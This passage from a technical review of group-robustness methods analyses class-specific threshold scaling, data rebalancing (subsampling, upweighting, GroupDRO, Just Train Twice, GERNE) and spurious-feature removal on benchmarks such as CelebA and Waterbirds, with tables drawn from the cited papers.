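The training counts in CelebA show how much a single scaling factor can correct. There are 3.1 non-blond faces for every blond one among women, and 48 among men. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. A classifier that weighs gender according to the counts starts with these ratios as its odds against "blond". Multiplying the "blond" score by 12.3 changes the odds to 3.9 to 1 in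 favour for women and 3.9 to 1 against for men, and any other factor would move one of the two further from even.

On Waterbirds, the odds before scaling are 62 to 1 against "waterbird" on land and 5.7 to 1 in favour on water. Multiplying the odds of "waterbird" by the best factor, 3.3, makes them 19 to 1 against on land and 19 to 1 in favour on water. The same calculation for CivilComments leaves the odds almost even.

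| Dataset | Odds against the rarer class, by attribute | Best factor | Odds remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 5.1 to 1 with an identity mentioned, 11.6 to 1 without | 7.7 | 1.5 to 1 |
| CelebA | 3.1 to 1 for women, 48 to 1 for men | 12.3 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Waterbirds | 62 to 1 on land, 1 to 5.7 on water | 3.3 | 19 to 1 |

On CelebA, ERM fails on blond men largely because blond faces are rare, and a network can correct this without learning to ignore gender. On Waterbirds, the background causes most of the failure. The two minority groups also belong to different classes, so changing the threshold to raise accuracy for waterbirds on land lowers it for landbirds on water.

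Experiments on last-layer retraining fit this account. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) retrained the last layer on held-out data without rebalancing, with equal sampling of classes, and with equal sampling of groups. The last column below shows how much of the gain from balancing groups they obtained by balancing classes alone.

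| Dataset | No balancing | Classes balanced | Groups balanced | Share from classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 57.6 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 94% |
| CelebA | 41.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 | 71% |
| MultiNLI | 64.6 | 64.7 | 70.8 | 2% |

MultiNLI's three classes are equally common, so balancing them changes nothing. I leave out Waterbirds because its held-out images already have balanced backgrounds. The datasets fall in the order we would expect from the class odds. However, retraining with balanced classes can also change the direction of the weights somewhat, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

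Changing the direction of the last layer's weights requires data with better group balance. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* varied the group balance of both the training data and the held-out data, and found that retraining tended to beat ERM only when the held-out data was better balanced. After such retraining, a threshold may have little left to correct. When Wei and colleagues applied class-specific scaling to a Waterbirds model whose last layer they had already retrained on balanced groups, its average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 93.0% and its worst-group accuracy stayed at 92.0%.

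Correcting scores by group instead of by class can also change the direction. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* trains a linear layer that scores each group, corrects for how common each group is, and then adds up the weights of the groups that share a class. In the parallelogram model, the weights for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land contain the spurious direction with opposite signs. Adding them cancels it and leaves a score based on V⁻¹Δ_core, which scaling the ERM score by class could not produce.

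### Scaled ERM as a baseline

If a threshold shift alone can raise worst-group accuracy this much, a new training method should have to beat scaled ERM, but several do not. Seo and Han found that neither Learning from Failure nor Just Train Twice beats it on CelebA. Reweighting the classes during training gives average and worst-group accuracies that lie on the curve traced by scaling ERM, so choosing a scaling factor achieves the same result without another training run.

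The figures from Wei and colleagues support the result for Just Train Twice. They are the average and worst-group accuracies of the same classifier, with the average weighted by each group's share of the training data.

| Method | CelebA: average | Worst | Waterbirds: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.3 | 44.9 | 98.1 | 70.7 |
| Scaled ERM | 90.7 | 79.4 | 98.0 | 77.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 87.8 | 79.7 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
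| GroupDRO | 92.6 | 88.2 | 93.0 | 89.9 |

On CelebA, Just Train Twice matches scaled ERM on worst-group accuracy, but its average accuracy is 2.9 points lower. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy is 9 points higher than that of scaled ERM, so it must do more there than move the threshold. GroupDRO beats scaled ERM on both measures on CelebA. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of the scaling results. An earlier version of Seo and Han's paper, *Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, states that the gains of existing methods come "mainly" from trading away average accuracy. The 2025 version says only that gains "often" come with such a loss, which fits the evidence better.

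The distribution of a method's gains across groups can also suggest whether they come from a threshold shift. *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2024) examined which predictions on CelebA depended on spurious features before and after applying its method. The dependence fell for blond faces and rose for non-blond ones, and average accuracy fell because most faces are not blond. A threshold shift would produce the same kind of gain for one whole class at the expense of the other, although the paper describes the change in terms of features.

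The gain from scaling depends on the ERM model it starts from. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for ERM on CelebA and chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Without any scaling, their model reached 79.7% on the worst group, compared with 34.5% for the model Seo and Han started from. Selecting a model this way uses the same validation labels as scaling and may achieve a similar shift, so Seo and Han's 48-point gain would be much smaller if they started from a model chosen this way. Scaling still has the advantage of needing only one trained network.

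Seo and Han choose the scaling factor separately for each measure, so the best average accuracy and the best worst-group accuracy in a row of their tables come from different factors. In the invented example above, such a row would combine an average of 96% with a worst-group accuracy of 81%, although no threshold gives both. The plotted curves show the pairs that one classifier can reach.

A different kind of audit shows how badly different thresholds can distort a comparison between methods. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compares a method that optimizes thresholds with others that keep the default. Its groups are combinations of demographic attributes, and each group contains both classes. The threshold method loses 13.3 points of worst-group accuracy on average, but the loss shrinks to 3.2 points when each group is scored by the mean of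 its accuracies on the two classes. About three quarters of the apparent harm therefore came from the choice of threshold, which was aimed at balanced accuracy.

### Robust coverage

Comparing whole curves is awkward when there are many methods, so Seo and Han summarize each curve in one number, which they call robust coverage. For every level c of average accuracy, they take the best worst-group accuracy among the factors whose average is at least c. Robust coverage is the area under the result:

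robust coverage = ∫₀¹ max { WGA(s) : average(s) ≥ c } dc.

Levels of average accuracy that no scaling factor reaches add zero to the score. A method scores well if some scaling factor gives it high worst-group accuracy and it keeps much of that accuracy as the required average accuracy rises.

The three thresholds in the invented example show how this works. For all levels up to 90.75%, the best worst-group accuracy is 81%. From there to 95.6% it is 62%, and from there to 96.2% it is 42%. The area is

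0.9075 × 0.811 + 0.0489 × 0.622 + 0.0057 × 0.422 = 0.769,

or 76.9%. Almost all of it (73.6 points) comes from the first term, which covers levels of average accuracy that few people would accept on CelebA. The choice between 91% and 96% average accuracy, which is the one a user faces, affects only the last 3 points. Two methods with nearly equal robust coverage can therefore differ a good deal in the range that matters, and the area is no substitute for the curve there.

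Noise can also inflate such an area. If researchers pick the best factors on the test set, they will partly pick factors that classified a few blond men correctly by chance. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), which uses a similar area for accuracy and fairness, avoids this by choosing the undominated classifiers on validation data and computing the area on test data. It also averages over several random seeds.

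Wei and colleagues summarize robustness differently. They keep one classifier fixed and vary the mix of groups on which it might be used. Their measure, δ-worst accuracy, is

min over g of Σ g_i × Acc_i, for mixes g within a distance δ of a reference mix r.

At δ = 0 this is the average accuracy under the reference mix, and for large δ it becomes worst-group accuracy. The table starts from equal weights for the four Waterbirds groups.

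| Method | δ = 0 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.5 | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled ERM | 88.6 | 85.5 | 80.4 | 77.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 89.6 | 88.6 | 87.1 | 86.2 |

Just Train Twice's lead grows from 1 point to 9 as the mix is allowed to drift. These figures are easier to use than an area under a curve for someone who has a rough idea of the future mix, because each column gives a result for one classifier in a stated range of conditions.

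A trained network's scores allow better trade-offs between average and worst-group accuracy than scaling with one factor per class can reach, even if the curve for that scaling is measured perfectly. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies decision rules that trade overall performance against fairness between groups, and proves that the best ones use a separate threshold for each group. The paper tries a grid of threshold sets and discards those that another set dominates. Seo and Han move toward group-specific thresholds with a version of their scaling that chooses factors separately for clusters of similar images.

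### The labels that the search needs

Choosing a scaling factor by worst-group accuracy requires validation images with group labels, and those labels may not exist. To test how many are needed, Seo and Han repeated the search with only 1% of the validation set, and scaling still improved worst-group accuracy.

This result is surprising on CelebA because 1% of the validation set is about 199 faces, and a random draw of that size would contain about two blond men. Roughly one draw in six would contain none. Two photographs are too few to estimate a group's accuracy, but the search adjusts only one number, and the larger groups also provide information about it. In the invented example, blond and non-blond women have equal accuracy when the threshold is −0.5. Moving the threshold there raises accuracy on blond men from 42% to 62%, even if the sample contains no blond men. With so few labels,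 the factor chosen from any one draw could still be far from the best one.

Ordinary class labels may be enough when the main problem is that one class is rare. In the example, equalizing the accuracy of the two classes puts the threshold near −0.74, which gives about 70% accuracy on blond men and 94.3% on average. Yang and colleagues report real cases where neither the training nor the validation data had attribute labels. Resampling to balance the classes raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 41.7% to 74.3% on CheXpert chest X-rays. On Waterbirds it went from 69.1% to 70.0%, well within the variation between training runs.

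## Rebalancing the training data and the group losses

Balancing the two classes barely helps on Waterbirds, because waterbirds on land remain just as rare among waterbirds. To make a model rely less on the background, training has to give more influence to the groups in which bird and background don't match. The majority groups then have less influence, so they lose some accuracy even when a method works perfectly. They often lose more, because several rebalancing methods also waste data.

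### Six algorithms

Subsampling keeps every example of the smallest group, draws a random sample of the same size from every other group, and runs ERM on the result. This leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of 4,795 images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA.

Upweighting (or reweighting) keeps all examples and multiplies the loss of each one by a weight that is inversely proportional to the size of its group. With four groups, the objective is

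minimize (1/n) Σ ω_i × loss_i,  where ω_i = n / (4 n_g).

| Waterbirds group | Images | Kept by subsampling | Weight per image when upweighting | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 56 | 0.34 | 73% → 25% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 56 | 6.5 | 4% → 25% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 56 | 21.4 | 1% → 25% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 56 | 1.1 | 22% → 25% |

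Resampling has the same expected loss as upweighting, but it draws examples from small groups more often instead of multiplying their losses.

GroupDRO minimizes the largest of the group losses, max over g of L_g. In the simple form that Phan and colleagues describe, each training step computes every group's loss and updates the network using only the gradient of the group with the highest loss. The group weights therefore change during training. A majority group has no influence on a step unless it currently has the highest loss, and a step that helps another group can raise the majority group's loss.

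In Just Train Twice, the training examples that the first model misclassifies form an error set E. The second model minimizes

λ × (sum of losses in E) + (sum of losses outside E).

If the first model classified images only by their background, E would contain exactly the 240 minority images of Waterbirds, and λ = 19 would give them the same total weight as the majority images. But a single λ cannot balance the two minority groups with each other.

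In practice the error set also contains majority examples, but this may do little harm. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses a different signal to find likely minority examples on Waterbirds, and flags about twice as many as there are. Retraining with more weight on the flagged examples still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the majority groups fell by one to two points. The paper's explanation is that extra weight on a majority example changes little if the model already classifies it correctly. These figures come from a single training run.

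Last-layer retraining applies subsampling to the last layer only. LaBonte and colleagues set out the original procedure in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*:

1. Train the whole network with ERM, then freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Take half of the validation set and subsample it until all groups are equally large.
3. Compute the embeddings of these images and fit a logistic regression to them, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.
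4. Repeat this for 10 random subsamples and average the results.
5. Use the other half of the validation set to choose the strength of the penalty.

On Waterbirds, half of the validation set contains about 66 images from each of the smallest groups, so each regression fits 2,048 weights to roughly 264 images. The averaging in step 4 recovers some of the information in the images that each subsample leaves out. LaBonte and colleagues use a variant that resamples the groups instead of discarding images. Its worst-group accuracy is 1.3 points higher than the original's on Waterbirds and 3.0 points higher on CivilComments, but 2.4 points lower on CelebA and 1.8 points lower on MultiNLI. The two versions also differ in their penalty and optimizer, so this comparison can't establish whether discarding images matters here.

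### A changed objective and a worse estimate

With unlimited training data, any drop in a method's average accuracy relative to ERM would be intended, because the method is designed to weight the groups equally and the average weights them unequally. In the Gaussian example with orthogonal directions, this intended drop was 3.3 points. With limited data, average accuracy drops further because the fitted model falls short of the best model for the equally weighted objective. A method that uses the data better can reduce this second drop without lowering worst-group accuracy.

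Subsampling and upweighting share the same ideal solution, so they differ only in the second loss. Welfert and colleagues compared how fast each method approaches that solution when it fits a last layer with squared loss. Let p be the number of embedding dimensions, n the number of examples, and n_min the size of the smallest group. The squared distance between the fitted and the ideal weights is then of the order of

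p / n for ERM and upweighting, and p / n_min for subsampling.

On Waterbirds, the advantage of upweighting over subsampling is much smaller than the 86-fold ratio of n to n_min suggests. These bounds omit constant factors, and the factor for upweighting grows with the weights, because a few heavily weighted images then determine much of the result. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σω)² / Σω², accounts for this. By this measure, upweighted Waterbirds is equivalent to about 650 equally weighted images, compared with 224 for subsampling. On CelebA the figures are about 20,200 and 5,548. With four groups, the effective size under upweighting can never exceed four times the size of the subsampled data.

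The simulations by Welfert and colleagues are consistent with the smaller estimate. Each minority group made up 1/64 of their data, and at that share upweighting's advantage under the formula is a factor of only 1.9. The fitted weights of all methods converged at similar rates, and Welfert and colleagues concluded that a tighter analysis may be possible. However, subsampling had a higher worst-group error when the samples were very small.

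When researchers train the whole network, average accuracy can differ greatly between the two methods. Seo and Han compared them on both image benchmarks, using training weights for their Waterbirds average.

| Method | Waterbirds: average | Worst | CelebA: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.2 | 76.3 | 95.5 | 34.5 |
| Reweighting groups | 95.1 | 86.1 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| Subsampling groups | 87.3 | 86.5 | 91.9 | 87.8 |

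On Waterbirds, subsampling and reweighting have nearly the same worst-group accuracy, but subsampling's average accuracy is 7.8 points lower. Seo and Han attribute this gap to subsampling dropping 95% of the training images. Reweighting lowers average accuracy by only 2.1 points relative to ERM, so most of subsampling's 9.9-point loss was avoidable. Some of the 2.1-point loss may also be unintended, since reweighting has to learn from the same 56 waterbirds on land.

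Subsampling discards an even larger share of CelebA's images (97%), yet average accuracy is only 1.0 point lower than with reweighting. The number of images left seems to matter more than the share discarded. A pretrained network can learn to recognize blond hair from the remaining 5,548 faces, but 112 landbirds are too few to show the variety of landbird species.

### The best weights for last-layer retraining

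Stromberg and colleagues derived how much extra weight a rare class needs when retraining data are scarce, using squared loss and their Gaussian model with two classes. Let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of the rare and the common class, and let δ be the number of dimensions divided by the number of retraining examples. The weight on the rare class that gives both classes the same error is

π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) × δ / (2π₊ − δ).

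The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. The second is an offset that disappears when data are plentiful or the classes are equally common. A high-dimensional model can fit the rare class's few training examples closely without learning a rule that generalizes. The training losses on those examples then understate the errors on new examples of that class, and the extra weight compensates for this gap.

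In this example, the rare class has 20% of the data, there are five examples per dimension (δ = 0.2), and the class means are 2 standard deviations from the ideal boundary. The usual weight is 4 and the corrected one is 7. Solving Stromberg and colleagues' equations for this case gives the following error rates (in percent), which separate the intended loss from the avoidable one.

| Data and method | Rare class | Common class | Average |
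|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, no weights | 6.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited, weighted or subsampled | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Limited, no weights | 9.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Limited, weight 4 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Limited, weight 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Limited, subsampled | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

With unlimited data, balancing raises the average error by only 0.5 points. With limited data, subsampling raises it by 5.9 points and lowers the rare class's error by only 0.3 points, which comes close to levelling down. Both weights do far better than subsampling. In this model, the corrected weight gives exactly the same error as a balanced sample of the effective sample size above.

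Stromberg and colleagues describe the corrected weight as much better than the usual one for these same settings, but their equations give a gain of only about 0.1 points on the rare class, while the average error rises by 1.1 points. Someone who cares about both would probably choose the usual weight here and accept a small gap between the classes.

The correction matters more as data become scarcer, and it works only if δ is smaller than 2π₊, that is, if a subsampled dataset would have more examples than dimensions. Beyond that limit, the rare class has the higher error no matter how large its weight is. By a naive count, last-layer retraining is often beyond the limit. The Waterbirds validation set has 266 waterbirds, so balancing its classes by subsampling would leave 532 images for 2,048 dimensions.

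Retraining works anyway, probably because networks use few of these dimensions. In the embeddings of a ResNet-34, Stromberg and colleagues found that three directions captured 99% of the variance on CelebA, and two did so on an aeroplane and truck task from CIFAR-10. They used these smaller numbers to calculate δ. With only 20 retraining images, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 instead of 3.8 for straight hair in CelebA, and 21.5 instead of 10.1 for aeroplanes. The corrected weights lowered the worst-class error in both cases. However, they did not exactly match the best weight on CelebA, and the aeroplane results are noisy because 20 images contain only one or two aeroplanes. The formula covers only classes, so it does not directly apply to four groups, although Stromberg and colleagues note that their framework would allow group weights.

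### Why discarding data can still help

Weighting the group losses can lose its effect when a model is large enough to fit every training example, because the losses then approach zero and multiplying them by a constant hardly changes the final model. For a linear classifier on separable data, gradient descent converges to the max-margin classifier whatever the weights are. Subsampling changes that classifier because it removes some of the points that determine the margin. This fits a 2020 result by Sagawa and others. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) summarizes their finding that, in very large models, subsampling the majority group gave a low minority error, while upweighting the minority group failed.

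Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain why removing points can help a max-margin classifier. In one dimension, its threshold lies halfway between the highest example of the lower class and the lowest example of the upper class. In a normal distribution, the most extreme of 10,000 examples lies about 3.7 standard deviations from the mean, but the most extreme of 100 lies only about 2.3 away. If one class has 10,000 examples and the other has 100, the threshold therefore moves about 0.7 standard deviations towards the small class, which raises that class's error. Subsampling the large class to 100 examples moves the threshold back near the midpoint between the class means.

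The result depends on the tails of the distribution. A uniform distribution has a fixed endpoint, and even a modest sample contains points near it. Unequal class sizes therefore hardly move the threshold, and discarding data doesn't help.

When the groups rather than the classes differ in size, the most extreme examples change the direction of the weights. Suppose the majority examples spread further than the minority examples by more than the distance between the two attribute means. The minority examples are then too far from the decision boundary to affect the margin, and Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that ERM converges to the classifier it would learn without the minority groups. In this case, subsampling has a lower worst-group error. But the condition is hard to meet. With normal noise and the group sizes of Waterbirds, the spreads would differ by only about 1.3 standard deviations,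 so the attribute means would have to be closer together than that.

Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on subsampled data raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. Keeping only the four directions with the most variance gave similar gains (66% to 89% and 40% to 83%). Histograms of the main feature on Waterbirds showed tails, as the theory requires. But these experiments compare subsampling with ERM, not with upweighting, so they do not show that discarding data is the best way to balance it.

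*The Group Robustness is in the Details*, by LaBonte and colleagues, directly compares methods of balancing classes. The networks were trained almost to zero training loss, which took about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA. On CelebA and CivilComments, upweighting and resampling the rare class each raised worst-group accuracy at first, but it later collapsed to about the level reached without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe the network overfits the minority group within the rare class, such as the blond men in CelebA, because it is trained on those few examples so often. Well-tuned early stopping appears to prevent the collapse, but tuning it may require group labels.

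Subsampling the common class avoided the collapse on CelebA. It keeps every blond man and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. It did harm on Waterbirds, because cutting the landbirds to a third also cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. In Seo and Han's results, subsampling by class likewise raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 65.7% on CelebA and lowered it from 76.3% to 72.8% on Waterbirds.

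LaBonte and colleagues therefore propose a mixture of subsampling and resampling. It discards part of the common class, then resamples the rare class to correct the remaining imbalance. The network trains on more of the common class than with full subsampling, and repeats the rare examples less often than with full resampling. The mixture had the highest worst-group accuracy of the balancing methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA it greatly reduced the collapse but did not beat subsampling.

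### Choosing which examples to keep

Subsampling discards images at random, whereas coreset selection chooses a small subset that should train a model almost as well as the full dataset. Most selection methods rank examples by how difficult they are for a network. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) tested these methods on ten datasets with spurious correlations, and they did not reliably produce models with high worst-group accuracy. A network trained on Waterbirds has a high loss on an ordinary duck photographed in a forest, so a difficulty score mostly reflects the background.

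In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi try to score the two features separately, without group labels:

1. Train a first network, and after each pass give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss. The network then learns mainly the background.
2. Freeze it and train a second network, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second one's scores. Since the background is already accounted for, the second network has to learn the bird.
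3. Average each example's loss over training in both networks. The first average measures how misleading the background is, and the second how hard the bird is to recognize.
4. Keep the examples with misleading backgrounds, and fill the remaining places with other examples that cover the full range of bird difficulty.

An ordinary model then trains on the selected subset. The table compares the results on Waterbirds when the subset contains 10% of the images.

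| Training data | Group labels for training | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, classes balanced | no | 98.0 | 81.2 |
| All images, groups balanced | yes | 98.2 | 90.0 |
| 10%, random | no | 96.7 | 62.2 |
| 10%, random within balanced groups | yes | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| 10%, by difficulty and CLIP similarity | no | 96.8 | 90.4 |
| 10%, Fazla and Hashemi | no | 92.8 | 91.9 |

Compared with class-balanced training, the new method gains 10.8 points in worst-group accuracy and loses 5.1 points in average accuracy, or 0.48 points lost per point gained. The paper's text gives the gain as 11.33 points in one place and 10.44 in another. Much of the loss seems to come from the small number of images. Balancing the groups on all images lost no average accuracy and came within 2 points of the new method's worst-group accuracy, although it needs group labels. An older selection method, which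 combines difficulty with similarity in CLIP's latent space, had 4 points higher average accuracy than the new method and only 1.5 points lower worst-group accuracy.

On two other datasets, Fazla and Hashemi's method raised both average and worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy rose from 83.3% to 86.9% on UrbanCars and from 76.0% to 91.8% on coloured digits. The average for the digits cannot weight groups by their share of the training data, because 99.5% of the digits belong to majority groups and ERM would then score far above 76%. On MetaShift, worst-group accuracy rose by 6.3 points but average accuracy fell by 2.3.

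Discarding fewer images should reduce the loss of accuracy. In *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) estimate which training examples cause a model's failures on minority groups and remove only those. This removes few examples, whereas balancing the groups can discard most of a dataset.

### Updates that protect the other groups

GroupDRO keeps all the data but can still harm the majority groups, because each step follows the gradient of one group. If that gradient points against another group's gradient, the step raises the other group's loss. Controllable Prompt Tuning, the method of Phan and colleagues, looks for a step that takes every group into account. It combines the group gradients,

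d = Σ w_k ∇L_k,  with weights w_k that are at least 0 and add up to 1,

and moves the model against d. For a small step, the loss of group k changes in proportion to −d · ∇L_k. Requiring d · ∇L_k ≥ 0 for every k therefore ensures that no group's training loss rises.

Many sets of weights meet this condition, and Phan and colleagues use an entropy term to choose among them. They apply the softmax function to the group losses, which gives positive numbers p_k that add up to 1, and compute the entropy −Σ p_k log p_k, which is highest when all losses are equal. The method picks the weights whose step aligns best with the direction that raises this entropy fastest.

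On its own, the entropy term would even out the losses partly by making the better groups worse (levelling down). For example, if one group has a loss of 1.0 and the other three have losses of 0.2, the direction that increases entropy fastest gives the first group's gradient a weight of +0.20 and each of the others −0.07. The condition on the group gradients is meant to prevent levelling down, but the version that Phan and colleagues use relaxes the condition. While the losses are unequal, only the worst group is fully protected. Any other group's loss may rise, though by no more than it would if the step followed the entropy direction. Once the losses are nearly equal, the method averages the gradients.

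On MetaShift, a ResNet-50 trained with plain averaging of the group gradients had a worst-group accuracy of 62.8%, hardly better than ERM's 62.1%. Adding the entropy term raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% and average accuracy from 76.1% to 78.2%. On a vision transformer, the term raised worst-group accuracy by less, from 74.7% to 77.0%.

The last part is a control vector c, which multiplies the group losses before the method balances them. A group with twice the factor of another ends up with about half its loss. Phan and colleagues show the effect on each group of CelebA after one pass through the data.

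| Method | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 92.0 | 92.5 | 91.5 | 86.1 |
| Equal factors | 92.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 91.7 |
| Double factor for blond men | 92.0 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 95.6 |
| Double factor for blond women | 91.2 | 91.8 | 95.2 | 95.0 |

With equal factors, all four groups did better than with GroupDRO, so helping blond men did not require GroupDRO's lower accuracy on the majority groups. Changing the factors does involve a trade-off. Doubling the factor for blond women raised accuracy for both blond groups and lowered it for both non-blond groups by about 1.7 points, as shifting the decision threshold would. Doubling the factor for blond men overshot, and non-blond men became the worst group at 91.1%.

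Training a whole network for every control vector would take a lot of compute, so Phan and colleagues freeze a pretrained transformer and train only a prompt, a short series of extra vectors inserted among the network's inputs. On Waterbirds the prompt has 94,000 trainable parameters, compared with 23 million in a ResNet-50. Each control vector still needs its own prompt and training run, whereas class-specific scaling produces a whole curve from one trained model.

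The method's headline result on Waterbirds combines the new update rule with a different network. An ablation separates the two.

| Waterbirds | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ERM | 97.1 | 70.0 |
| ResNet-50, GroupDRO | 93.2 | 86.7 |
| ResNet-50, new update rule | 90.9 | 91.9 |
| Transformer with prompt, ERM | 97.5 | 64.4 |
| Transformer with prompt, new update rule | 96.3 | 93.5 |

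As noted earlier, one of the two figures for the new rule on a ResNet-50 must be wrong, but a small correction would not change the comparison. On that network, the rule raises worst-group accuracy well above GroupDRO's but has a lower average. The average is high only with the transformer, so the update rule alone does not explain it. Phan and colleagues conclude that their method benefits little from a more powerful network. This is true for worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which differs by 1.6 points, and for both measures on CelebA, which differ by less than a point, but not for average accuracy on Waterbirds, which differs by more than 5 points. The ablation also changes both the pretrained network and the number of trainable parameters, so it does not show which of them preserves the average.

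### Going beyond equal weights

Equal group weights are a natural choice for maximizing the group mean, but the worst group may need more. GERNE, a method from 2025, makes the degree of rebalancing adjustable. Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, draw two batches of images at every step. Both contain equally many examples of each class. The first has the usual mix of attributes within each class, and the second a more balanced mix. GERNE then extrapolates from the first loss through the second:

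L = L_balanced + β (L_balanced − L_biased).

This has the same expected value as training on a single batch in which the share of attribute a within class y is

α + c(β + 1) × (1/A − α),

where α is the share in the training data, A is the number of attribute values, and c, between 0 and 1, sets how much more balanced the second batch is. If c(β + 1) is 0, GERNE is class-balanced ERM. At 1 it matches group resampling, and above 1 the minority groups outnumber the majority groups. On Waterbirds, land backgrounds make up 5% of the waterbird images at 0, 50% at 1 and 72% at 1.5. The upper limit is about 2.1, where the majority groups would disappear.

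With unlimited data, going beyond 1 would make little sense on a dataset like Waterbirds, because the model would learn to use the background in reverse. With few minority images, it can correct for overfitting, as the offset of Stromberg and colleagues does. In an example from Asaad and colleagues, only 0.5% of the coloured digits are minority images. Both β = 0 and β = 1 gave nearly perfect accuracy on the minority images in the training set, but β = 1 gave lower training accuracy on the majority images and higher accuracy on new, balanced data. Training became unstable at β = 1.2 and diverged above the theoretical limit of 1.22.

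GERNE's gain over resampling varies widely. On coloured digits, it raised the group mean by at most 0.2 points. On a dataset of faces with age as the label and gender as the spurious attribute, it raised minority accuracy from 72.1% to 85.2%. Asaad and colleagues tuned c and β for GERNE but kept both fixed for resampling, so some of this gain may come from the extra tuning. They also point out that GERNE can have the same expected loss as resampling but a different variance, which may help training find solutions that carry over better to new data. Reweighting and resampling also have equal expected losses, but in the benchmark results of Yang and colleagues, reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds and resampling only 77.7%.

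With group labels for the training set, GERNE's worst-group accuracy is 90.2% on Waterbirds, 92.0% on CelebA and 74.7% on CivilComments, the highest in the comparison on the last two. When neither the training nor the validation data have group labels, it drops to 74.2% on CelebA but only to 89.9% on Waterbirds, whose validation set has balanced backgrounds. The main results for these three datasets don't include average accuracy, although a model trained with minority groups outnumbering majority groups would be expected to lose most on the training-weighted average.

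## Removing spurious features from the representation

Rebalancing gives the minority groups more influence, but the background usually stays in the embedding, where the last layer can still use it. Other methods try to remove it by deleting a spurious input, switching off parts of the latent space, or training the network until the same bird has nearly the same embedding on land and on water. Removing spurious features can lower accuracy even when the core features alone determine the label.

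### Why deleting a feature can raise the error

Khani and Liang studied linear regression without noise. The core features z determine both the target, y = θ*·z, and the spurious feature, s = β*·z. So s adds no information about y beyond what z provides, and deleting it leaves z intact. A "core model" predicts y from z alone, and a "full model" uses both z and s. Because there are fewer training examples than features, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and training yields the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

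Their simplest case has two core features and a single training example:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂,  s = z₁ + αz₂,  example: z = (1, 0), s = 1, y = 2.

The example contains no information about z₂. The core model fits it with weights (2, 0), whose sum of squares is 4. The full model can put a weight of 1 on both z₁ and s, which gives a sum of squares of 2. Its prediction is then z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

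| Model | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 2z₁ | 4z₂² |
| Full | 2z₁ + αz₂ | (2 − α)²z₂² |

Deleting s raises the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. At α = 2 the full model is exactly right, even though z₂ never varied in its training data. At α = −1 the full model's squared error is 9z₂², and deleting s reduces the error.

The general condition depends on which directions the training data cover. Let Π be the projection onto the directions that occur in the training examples, and let Σ = E[zzᵀ] describe how the test data vary. The full model gives the spurious feature the weight

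w = θ*ᵀΠβ* / (1 + β*ᵀΠβ*).

In the unseen directions, the best weight for the spurious feature would be

w_best = β*ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)θ* / β*ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β*.

Under Khani and Liang's condition, the full model has the lower error exactly when w has the same sign as w_best and is less than twice its size. The spurious feature helps if its relation to the target in the seen directions predicts their relation in the unseen directions reasonably well. In the example, w is 1 and w_best is 2/α, so the full model again has the lower error when α is between 0 and 4.

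Since Σ differs between groups, the same deletion can help one group and harm another. Suppose y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the only training example is z = (1, 0, 0). The full model then predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, which has the correct coefficient for z₂ but the wrong sign for z₃. If z₂ and z₃ are uncorrelated with mean zero, deleting s lowers the error in groups where the variance of z₃ is more than a third of that of z₂, and raises it in the others. (The paper's text swaps z₂ and z₃ here.) Khani and Liang prove that deletion can raise or lower the error even when the data are balanced so that s and y are independent in both training and test.

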